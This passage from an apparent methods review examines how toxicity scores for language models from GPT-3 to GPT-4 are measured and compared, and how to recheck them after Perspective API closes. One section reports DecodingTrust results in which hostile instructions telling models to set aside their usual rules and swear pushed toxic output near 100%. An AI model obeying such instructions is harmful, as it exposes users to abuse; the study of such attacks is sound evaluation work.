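GPT-3's toxicity probability of 0.50 is the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25, while these percentages are shares of continuations. Comparing them directly, as some readers do, gives a misleading fall in toxicity from 50% for GPT-3 to 6.48% for GPT-3.5 and 0.73% for GPT-4. If GPT-3.5 wrote toxic text 6.48% of the time on every prompt, its chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be 1 − (1 − 0.0648)²⁵, or 0.81, which would make it look more toxic than GPT-3. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 0.17.

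Those conversions aren't reliable estimates, since prompts vary widely in risk and OpenAI may have included toxic ones. They do show that the apparent order of the models can depend on the metric. The classifier also changed between 2020 and 2023, and GPT-3 was a base model while the other two were assistants. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 figures can be compared with each other, with caution, but not with the 0.50.

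People also tend to describe the result more broadly as they repeat it. Morrison Foerster's *GPT-4 Release*, a law firm's briefing, describes the test as a measure of how often the models generate harmful output. A test of this kind would mostly miss text that is harmful but not rude.

### GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in one study

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) make the comparison that OpenAI's figures don't allow. They used Perspective API to score 25 continuations per prompt from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used fixed versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so later changes to those models couldn't affect the results, but nobody could hold the classifier to one version.

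They used two sets of about 1,200 prompts. One was a random sample of the non-toxic prompts, and the other consisted of toxic prompts that the dataset marks as "challenging". They gave the two newer models either an ordinary instruction to be helpful and continue the text, or a hostile one that set aside the usual rules and invited rude language. The toxicity probabilities were:

| Model | Instruction | Random non-toxic prompts | Challenging prompts |
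|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Davinci) | None | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 1.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 0.3% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Hostile | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | Hostile | 100% | 100% |

On ordinary prompts with an ordinary instruction, GPT-3's successors score far lower than GPT-3 does. The largest GPT-3 model scored 31%, while GPT-3.5 scored 1.2%. Two smaller versions of GPT-3 scored 26% and 30%, so size alone doesn't seem to have much effect. Known errors in the classifier are also too small to explain the gap. The API flagged very few of GPT-3.5's continuations, rightly or wrongly, so for errors to explain GPT-3's score, the API would have to wrongly flag harmless text from GPT-3 far more often than harmless text from GPT-3.5.

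The drop from 100% to about 32% on the challenging prompts is less informative because of how Gehman and colleagues chose the prompts. The set appears to be the roughly 1,200 prompts that had led all five of their base models, including GPT-3, to write highly toxic text. GPT-3 was bound to do badly on these prompts, since they were chosen partly for its toxic responses. To compare the generations fairly on difficult prompts, researchers would need to choose the prompts using models outside the comparison.

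The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is much smaller in the study than the ninefold gap OpenAI reported. On the challenging prompts, the two models are level. On the random prompts, GPT-3.5 scores 1.2% and GPT-4 scores 0.3%, or about 14 prompts against 4, which suggests an improvement but is too few to show how large it is. These results don't refute OpenAI's figures. With 25 continuations per prompt, a toxicity probability of 32% is consistent with a toxic fraction anywhere from 1.3% to 32%, so the two models could have the same toxicity probability and very different toxic fractions. OpenAI may also have tested a different version of GPT-3.5.

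With the hostile instruction, the newer models' advantage over GPT-3 disappeared. On random non-toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity rose from 0.13 to 0.76 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.11 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Wang and colleagues then tried 33 other instructions designed to provoke toxic text, and GPT-4's output was again scored as more toxic than GPT-3.5's on average. They suggest GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including bad ones. InstructGPT had shown the same tendency a year earlier.

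The near-100% figures show how easily the models' style could be changed, but they don't measure how much real abuse the models would write. The instructions that raised scores the most told the models explicitly to swear, and Perspective API responds strongly to swear words. A model that adds profanity to a harmless sentence on request gets a high score without attacking anybody.

Low scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 therefore reflect what these models wrote when nobody was trying to make them rude. The scores are useful for judging everyday use, but they don't show that training removed the ability to write toxic text. The results with hostile instructions show that the models could still write it.

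### Comparing figures from different papers

GPT-3 itself shows how far two papers' figures can differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Three sets of researchers tested the Davinci version on non-toxic prompts:

| Test | Continuations per prompt | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 2020 | 25 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| *DecodingTrust*, 2023 | 25 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
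| HELM, rescored April 2023 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Assuming OpenAI didn't alter GPT-3 between tests, the same model's toxicity probability fell by 81% from the first row to the last. Even the two tests with 25 continuations differ by 38%. The prompts, sampling settings and classifier version all varied, and perhaps the length of the continuations did too.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (May 2026), a replication study, ran GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts and scored the results with Perspective API. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and its parameters haven't changed, so any difference from the 2020 figures has to come from the test. If a paper compares a new model's toxicity probability of 0.30 with GPT-3's 0.50 from 2020, the improvement is no larger than the drop in GPT-3's own score when it was retested. The same problem applies to the many papers that still use GPT-2.

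Comparisons between companies' models have the same weakness. *OPT* (2022) introduced OPT-175B, Meta's openly available counterpart to GPT-3, and reported that it was more toxic than both Davinci and Google's PaLM. It followed the PaLM paper's protocol: 10,000 random prompts, 25 continuations of 20 tokens each, and average scores for prompts in different toxicity ranges. Using the same protocol answers most of the second question. But Google hadn't released PaLM, so its figures almost certainly came from Google's own paper. Although that paper had appeared only a month earlier, the two sets of scores may come from different versions of the classifier, because Jigsaw probably made a large update in 2022 and *OPT* gives no scoring dates.

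HELM's scores for OPT-175B and Davinci don't support the OPT paper's finding that OPT-175B is more toxic. With the April 2023 classifier, OPT-175B had a toxic fraction of 0.024 on non-toxic prompts and 0.081 on toxic ones, compared with 0.027 and 0.100 for Davinci. OPT-175B's scores are slightly lower, but the differences are within sampling error. HELM's protocol differs from the OPT paper's, and different companies ran the two models, so this doesn't prove the original result wrong, but readers shouldn't rely on that result. The OPT team plausibly attributed its finding to the model having learned from unmoderated social media posts, but a plausible cause doesn't make up for the difference appearing in only one of the two tests.

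*GLM-130B* (2022), by contrast, claims that a new Chinese and English model is less toxic than GPT-3. The researchers let continuations run to 128 tokens but scored only the first complete sentence of each, because Perspective scores seemed to rise with sentence length. This was a sensible precaution, since in other comparisons a model may score higher only because it tends to write longer sentences. GLM-130B scored lower than Davinci for every range of prompt toxicity. HELM's rescored figures for non-toxic prompts also favor GLM-130B, with a toxic fraction of 0.022 against Davinci's 0.027, but a gap of that size could easily be chance.

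The OPT and PaLM papers both sorted their results by the toxicity scores Gehman and colleagues published for the prompts, so readers can't compare either paper's figures with those of a later paper that relabelled the prompts.

A developer may also switch classifiers between models. The new classifier may well be better, but its score for the new model can't be compared with the old classifier's score for the old model. The developer can fix this by running the new classifier on both models' text. If the developer publishes only the new model's score, that score isn't evidence that toxicity fell, however low it is.

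### What refusals do to a score

A refusal usually gets a low toxicity score because it's polite. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes declined to continue toxic prompts, apologizing and citing OpenAI's content policy. The benchmark scores these refusals as very successful continuations.

Refusals alone can greatly reduce a model's toxic fraction. Suppose a test has 20 hard prompts and 80 mild ones. An old model writes toxic text 50% of the time on the hard prompts and 2% of the time on the mild ones, so its toxic fraction is 11.6%. A new model refuses all the hard prompts and behaves exactly like the old one on the rest, so its toxic fraction is 1.6%, a fall of 86%.

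This is an improvement for users, because the toxic text never appears. But the two models are equally toxic on the 80 prompts that both continue, so the improvement is not evidence that the new model's writing is milder. If users find a way around the refusals, the new model may be as toxic as the old one.

Excluding the new model's refusals doesn't make the comparison fair. The new model's toxic fraction would then be 2%, still far below the old model's 11.6%, because the new model answered only the easy prompts. Researchers need to compare the models on the prompts both continued and report the refusal rate separately.

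Refusals also affect toxic fraction and toxicity probability differently. If a model writes toxic text 10% of the time on every prompt, its toxicity probability with 25 continuations is 0.93. If it then starts refusing half the time, its toxic fraction drops to 5% however the refusals are distributed. Its toxicity probability falls only to 0.72 if it refuses a random half of the continuations of each prompt, but to 0.46 if it always refuses half of the prompts and never the others. The same refusal rate can therefore look like a small or a large improvement in a paper that reports only one metric.

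Researchers can find most refusals by searching for stock phrases and reading a sample of the remaining low-scoring replies. They should also count replies that avoid the task in other ways, such as by commenting on the prompt or offering to help with something else. Like other counter-speech, some refusals may score high because they quote the offensive part of the prompt.

### Polite text that still does harm

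The last row of the first table in this section shows that the observed rate can fall simply because a model's toxic text becomes more polite. Training that rewards a respectful tone could cause this, because it would discourage insults and swearing, which Perspective API catches well, but do less to reduce stereotypes, condescension or calm arguments for excluding a group. The sensitivity of 0.25 in that row is close to the API's result on the implicit hate in ToxiGen.

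Similar failures appear outside hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which the API's F1 against human labels of political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any cut-off. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil texts that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) They also cite work showing that the API detects antisemitism only at a very basic level. Modern chatbots, like politicians, can express hostility in formal language.

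Ordinary chatbot answers already score so low that there is little room to measure progress. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) reports average scores of 0.031 for humanities topics and 0.018 for science and engineering, over about 3,000 items. The highest score in either group was 0.373, so the toxic fraction at the usual cut-off of 0.5 was zero. A later model can't improve on that, and a fall in the average from 0.031 to 0.020 would be almost no evidence of how toxic the model was.

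Some of the high scores in the study were false alarms of a kind that assistants are likely to produce. One came from a request to suggest a word to replace "stupid". A good answer has to mention words with similar meanings, and those words raise the API's score. A newer model that declined the request or answered more vaguely would get a lower toxicity score but be less useful. Other high scores occurred when people asked for insults or an aggressive conversation and the model complied.

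For these reasons, a fall in a modern assistant's score is best read as showing only that, with the instructions used in the test, the model wrote fewer passages resembling the comments that Jigsaw's crowd workers found rude. To show that politely worded abuse also fell, the developer would need people to read low-scoring text from both the old and new models. A classifier built for implicit hate could help choose which texts they read.

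### Verdicts on the claims

| Claim | Main weakness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity fell from GPT-1 to GPT-2 | A false-alarm rate one point higher for GPT-1 would explain it | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
| Toxicity fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | The scores are level | No evidence of a fall |
| InstructGPT is less toxic than GPT-3 | Holds only with an instruction to be respectful | Well supported with that instruction, false without it |
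| text-davinci-003 is less toxic than GPT-3 | No human ratings, and repetition may lower its score | Probably true, size uncertain |
| GPT-4 is less toxic than GPT-3.5 (0.73% against 6.48%) | OpenAI doesn't state the classifier, date or protocol with the figures | Probably true in OpenAI's test, but outsiders can't check the size or cause |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are less toxic than GPT-3 | No systematic human ratings, and some refusals | Strong evidence for ordinary instructions, but not for hostile ones |
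| Toxicity fell from 50% for GPT-3 to 0.73% for GPT-4 | The two figures use different metrics, protocols and probably classifier versions | Invalid comparison |
| OPT-175B is more toxic than GPT-3 | The difference disappears in HELM's rescored results | Doubtful |
| OPT-175B is more toxic than PaLM | PaLM's scores probably come from an earlier paper | Unresolved |
| GLM-130B is less toxic than GPT-3 | The difference in HELM is within sampling error | Possible, but small at most |

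## What can still be checked after the service closes

Readers could settle some of the doubtful claims about language models by scoring the models' text again or asking people to read it. Perspective API will be available for rescoring only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's closure notice. Jigsaw accepted requests for access and higher usage limits until February 2026, and it offers no direct help with migration. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone toxicity tool has fallen.

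Only people who already have access can still score text before the service closes. At the default limit of one request per second, scoring the 2.5 million continuations of a full RealToxicityPrompts run takes 29 days, so the run would have to start by early December. Scoring 10,000 continuations takes less than three hours. Researchers should store the texts, the complete API responses and the date, as *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* did for its 2026 replication.

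### Whether Jigsaw has released the model

Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining score distributions, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it. As an example of such a handover, they cite Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models that Meta transferred to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. They argue that a release would cost Jigsaw very little, but accept that it may not own everything it would need to publish.

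Jigsaw doesn't appear to have released the production classifier's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Its research page lists labelled comments, code and papers, but not the weights. Some of the instructions to crowd workers were already public.

If Jigsaw released the weights for the final version, anyone could keep scoring new text. Those weights wouldn't reproduce scores from 2020, because Jigsaw has changed the classifier since then. Jigsaw would also have to release the older versions to make those scores reproducible.

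### Which checks the closure ends

Without the weights, what readers can check depends on which texts and scores researchers have kept:

| Check | After 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recalculate a toxicity metric with a different cut-off or fewer continuations | Possible if the scores are available |
| Compare a text's old Perspective score with its 2026 score | Possible if someone stored both |
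| Score a new model's text with Perspective API | Impossible |
| Rescore an old model's text with Perspective API | Impossible |
| Test how a change in spelling, dialect or length affects a Perspective score | Impossible for new sentences |
| Score two models' texts with another classifier | Possible if the texts are available |
| Ask people to rate two models' texts | Possible if the texts are available |

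Researchers have to collect scores before the service closes if they want to find out whether the API ignores everything after 501 characters, or how it scores harmless sentences rewritten in African American English.

### The 2026 score archive

Hartmann and colleagues have preserved a partial record of the classifier's behaviour by scoring 77 public datasets and releasing the results. They sent 6,162,826 texts to the API between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and got scores for 5,897,618 of them. Most failures were in languages that the API doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each scored text has scores for all six production attributes and the time of the query, which is the closest available substitute for a version number.

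The archive contains record identifiers instead of the texts, so readers have to get the texts from the original datasets. This complies with those datasets' licences and limits the spread of abusive material, but some social media posts may no longer be available.

One of the datasets is RealToxicityPrompts. It has 198,231 rows, about twice the number of prompts, so the rows are probably the prompts and their human-written continuations. Readers can use them for a third measurement of the same texts, after those of 2020 and February 2023. If the number of toxic prompts in 2026 is very different from the 11,676 of 2023, the classifier changed again after February 2023, and papers published since then may not be comparable with one another.

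A similar count would be weaker evidence, because some scores could have risen while others fell. Cohere Labs released the rescored HELM prompts from its 2023 study, so readers can check this for those prompts by comparing individual scores.

The archive can also help readers check for bias. It includes 89,483 of the template sentences that Jigsaw's researchers created to test identity terms, so readers can calculate whether harmless sentences containing "gay" still score higher than others. It also covers HateCheck, the test suite with reclaimed slurs and counter-speech.

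Jigsaw could have updated the classifier during the three months of scoring. The archive allows a partial test, because some texts appear in it more than once. It has two copies of a 10,994-row German dataset, which Hartmann and colleagues scored separately. Some English comments probably also appear twice, since the archive includes the texts from the *Lost in Moderation* audit and two of the datasets the audit drew on. If identical texts got different scores on different dates, the classifier probably changed between those dates. Matching scores would show only that no update affected the scores of those texts.

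The archive can't provide a new toxicity figure for GPT-2 or GPT-3 on RealToxicityPrompts. With 25 continuations per prompt, either model's output would fill about 2.5 million rows, far more than the archive holds for that dataset. It also can't show what the API would have returned in an earlier year such as 2021. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparisons.

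### Choosing a replacement

A replacement should let researchers return to the same version later, and it should have a clear definition of what it measures. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets both requirements. The main options compare as follows:

| Replacement | Can researchers keep one version? | Who decides what counts as toxic? | Inherited bias |
|---|---|---|---|
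| Detoxify | Yes | Jigsaw, through its labelled data | Shares Jigsaw's labels and some known errors |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | No | OpenAI, through 13 fixed categories | Needs separate testing |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Yes, if they also keep the prompt | Whoever writes the policy in the prompt | Needs testing for each policy |
| Language model run by a provider | Only while the provider keeps it available | Whoever writes the prompt | Needs testing for each model and prompt |
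| Language model run locally | Yes, if they also keep the prompt | Whoever writes the prompt | Needs testing for each model and prompt |

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. The name covers several models, so a paper has to specify which one it used. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study that compares seven classifiers, describes two Detoxify models. Detoxify's developers trained "original" on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments and "unbiased" on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also labelled. s-nlp trained a third open classifier in the study, a RoBERTa model, on the English parts of Jigsaw's three public datasets. Switching between these tools therefore does little to avoid Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

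Detoxify's developers warn that it tends to score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author" and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. It covers seven languages, compared with 18 for Perspective API.

*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, rejects both Perspective API and Detoxify because their scores express how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. It attributes Detoxify's limitation to training on the same dataset as Perspective API. That overstates the overlap, because Detoxify's developers had only the public data, while Jigsaw also trained Perspective API on private comments. But a classifier trained to predict whether people find a comment toxic will have this limitation whichever comments it is trained on.

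OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and easy to use, as Perspective API was. It also has the same versioning problem, because OpenAI can change the model behind the name that users request.

Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are language models that check text against a written policy. Anyone can download their weights, so a researcher can keep using the same model. The policy defines what counts as a violation, so a study can measure hate speech, for example, instead of general rudeness. But two teams with different policies are using different measures, even if both report a "Llama Guard score", so a paper needs to publish the exact policy along with the model version.

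Researchers can also ask a general-purpose language model to rate toxicity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* reports correlations with human ratings of 0.77 for an OpenAI model and 0.72 for the much smaller Gemma3-4B. Its main analysis used Gemma because the OpenAI model cost nearly ten times as much. The ratings ran from 1 to 5, so they could represent severity directly. The correlations show how closely the models' ratings track human ones, but not whether the models treat dialects and social groups fairly.

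Providers can change or withdraw the judge models they host. Google has announced that it will start sending requests for gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash on 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026). A researcher's program could keep requesting the old model and receive ratings from the new one without an error message.

Running an open-weight model locally avoids the problem. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which language models detected harmful content more accurately than commercial moderation tools, but those studies tested proprietary models. Researchers therefore need to check a local model's accuracy on the kind of text they study.

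Researchers comparing two old models must score both models' texts with the same classifier, so a fixed version matters more than the best possible definition of toxicity. Detoxify is a reasonable first choice. Researchers should add a second classifier that wasn't trained on Jigsaw's labels, and have people read texts on which the two classifiers disagree and some on which they agree.

### Why agreement with Perspective is not validation

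Developers often recommend a replacement because its scores correlate with Perspective API's. On its sample of tweets, *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* found a correlation of 0.85 for Detoxify and 0.72 for OpenAI's endpoint. OpenAI's endpoint has no general toxicity score, so the paper used its highest category score for each tweet. The lower correlation may partly reflect this difference in what the tools measure, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's endpoint makes more mistakes.

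How closely Detoxify and Perspective API agree also depends on the text. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a study of ways to make language models less toxic, reports a correlation of 0.91 between their scores on text from Google's Gemma-2-2B. It checked only one randomly chosen version of the model, so the result may not apply to its other experiments.

High correlation between two tools doesn't show that either is correct. If two classifiers flag the same 50 of 1,000 continuations, and 30 of these are harmless sentences about gay people, the classifiers agree perfectly but 60% of their flags are wrong. Detoxify is especially likely to repeat Perspective API's errors, as it did with the harmless respelling "Cant fuhgit you".

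The toxicity scores in *Whispering Experts* closely followed Perspective API's, so the paper rightly used human raters to check whether its detoxification method worked. For Mistral-7B, raters judged the detoxified text less toxic in 37% of comparisons and the original less toxic in 12%. The benefit was smaller for GPT2-XL, where the figures were 28% and 23%.

### How to recheck an old result

Consider a paper that reports that model B is less toxic than model A, based on Perspective scores. A reader can recheck the claim without the API as follows:

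1. Find the stored continuations of both models. Look in the paper's repository and in collections such as those from HELM and Cohere Labs, then ask the authors. If the texts are lost but the models are still available, generate new ones with the original prompts and settings, and report this as a new test.
2. If the original scores are available, recalculate the published figures from them. This can reveal an arithmetic error, a different cut-off or missing texts before another classifier complicates the comparison.
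3. Score both sets of continuations with the same saved copy of an open classifier. Use the same maximum length and numerical precision for both. *"You" Is Not Toxic* cuts texts off at 256 tokens, which is enough for a 20-token continuation but not for a long chatbot reply.
4. Have people rate a sample from each model, including low-scoring texts, without telling them which model wrote which text.
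5. Choose one cut-off and apply it to both models. Report the results at other cut-offs too.
6. Publish the date, the exact classifier and software versions, all the settings, and the human ratings. Release the texts and scores if their licences allow it.

A cut-off that suits Perspective API may not suit another classifier. *"You" Is Not Toxic* uses 0.6 as the usual cut-off for Detoxify, taken from a study that applied it to Perspective API scores. It also tries a better-grounded method, which sets the cut-off so that the classifier flags the same share of texts as the reference labels mark toxic. For example, if raters judge 2% of all the continuations toxic, the cut-off is the score that 2% of them exceed.

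A reader comparing two models should set this cut-off on both models' texts combined. A separate cut-off for each model would force the classifier to reproduce the raters' result, so the classifier would add no independent evidence about which model is more toxic.

If the open classifier and the raters both find model B less toxic, the original claim is probably right about the direction of the change. The new figures can't be used to correct the reported size of that change, because they come from a different measure. If the raters find no difference, their judgments are more trustworthy than the classifiers' scores, provided the sample was large enough to detect the reported improvement.

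This procedure could help check several of the claims discussed earlier. The original study's continuations for GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are public, according to a summary of the 2023 rescoring written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. HELM's stored texts allow a similar check of text-davinci-003. But OpenAI didn't publish the continuations behind its figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so outsiders can't recheck that comparison this way.

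### Linking the old scale to a new one

A Perspective score for an old model can't be compared directly with a Detoxify score for a new one. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, the same 5 million tweets had an average score of 0.19 from Perspective API and 0.11 from Detoxify. The two tools' scores were highly correlated despite this difference, because correlation measures only whether scores rise and fall together.

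Texts with scores from both classifiers can provide a link. The score archive makes this possible after the closure, because anyone who retrieves the texts can run Detoxify on them. The figures below are invented. They divide 1,000 such texts by their Detoxify score and count how many Perspective API scored at 0.5 or more:

| Detoxify score | Linking texts | Flagged by Perspective | Share flagged | Share of new model's continuations |
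|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 800 | 8 | 1% | 95% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 150 | 45 | 30% | 4% |
| 0.6 or more | 50 | 45 | 90% | 1% |

To estimate the toxic fraction that Perspective API would have given the new model, multiply the last two columns and add the results:

0.95 × 1% + 0.04 × 30% + 0.01 × 90% = 3.05%.

A Detoxify cut-off of 0.6 would instead have given 1%. A reader comparing that with an old Perspective figure would have seen a large improvement that came only from changing classifiers.

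The 1% in the first row comes from only eight flagged texts, so it has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. Nearly all of this uncertainty carries over to the estimate because 95% of the new model's continuations are in that row. The archive has enough texts to reduce the sampling error, but adding more won't help if they are the wrong kind.

The link assumes that Perspective API would have flagged the new model's text as often as linking texts with similar Detoxify scores. Most texts in the archive are comments, posts and prompts, not chatbot replies. If Perspective API would have flagged 3% of the new model's low-scoring text instead of 1%, perhaps because the model often quotes insults to reject them, the model's toxic fraction would have been about 5%. If it would have flagged only 0.1%, the fraction would have been about 2.2%. After the closure, nobody can score the new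 model's text with Perspective API to measure the actual rate.

Researchers with access can reduce this problem by scoring several thousand continuations from current models before the end of December. They should include the kinds of models they expect to compare later. They should also leave some texts out when calculating the link, then test whether it predicts those texts' scores.

The archive can link scores only to the summer 2026 version of Perspective API. To link scores to the 2020 version, researchers need texts that were scored in 2020, such as the original study's continuations. Even then, a link based on GPT-2's text may not work for another model, because the API's updates changed different models' scores by different amounts.

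Two measures can't be correlated if one of them doesn't vary. In *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers*, for example, the language-model judge gave every dialogue the same rating.

Linking works best for toxic fraction. Toxicity probability also depends on how flagged continuations are distributed across prompts, which the average rates in the example don't capture. To link toxicity probability, researchers need the full set of continuations for each prompt, with scores from both classifiers.
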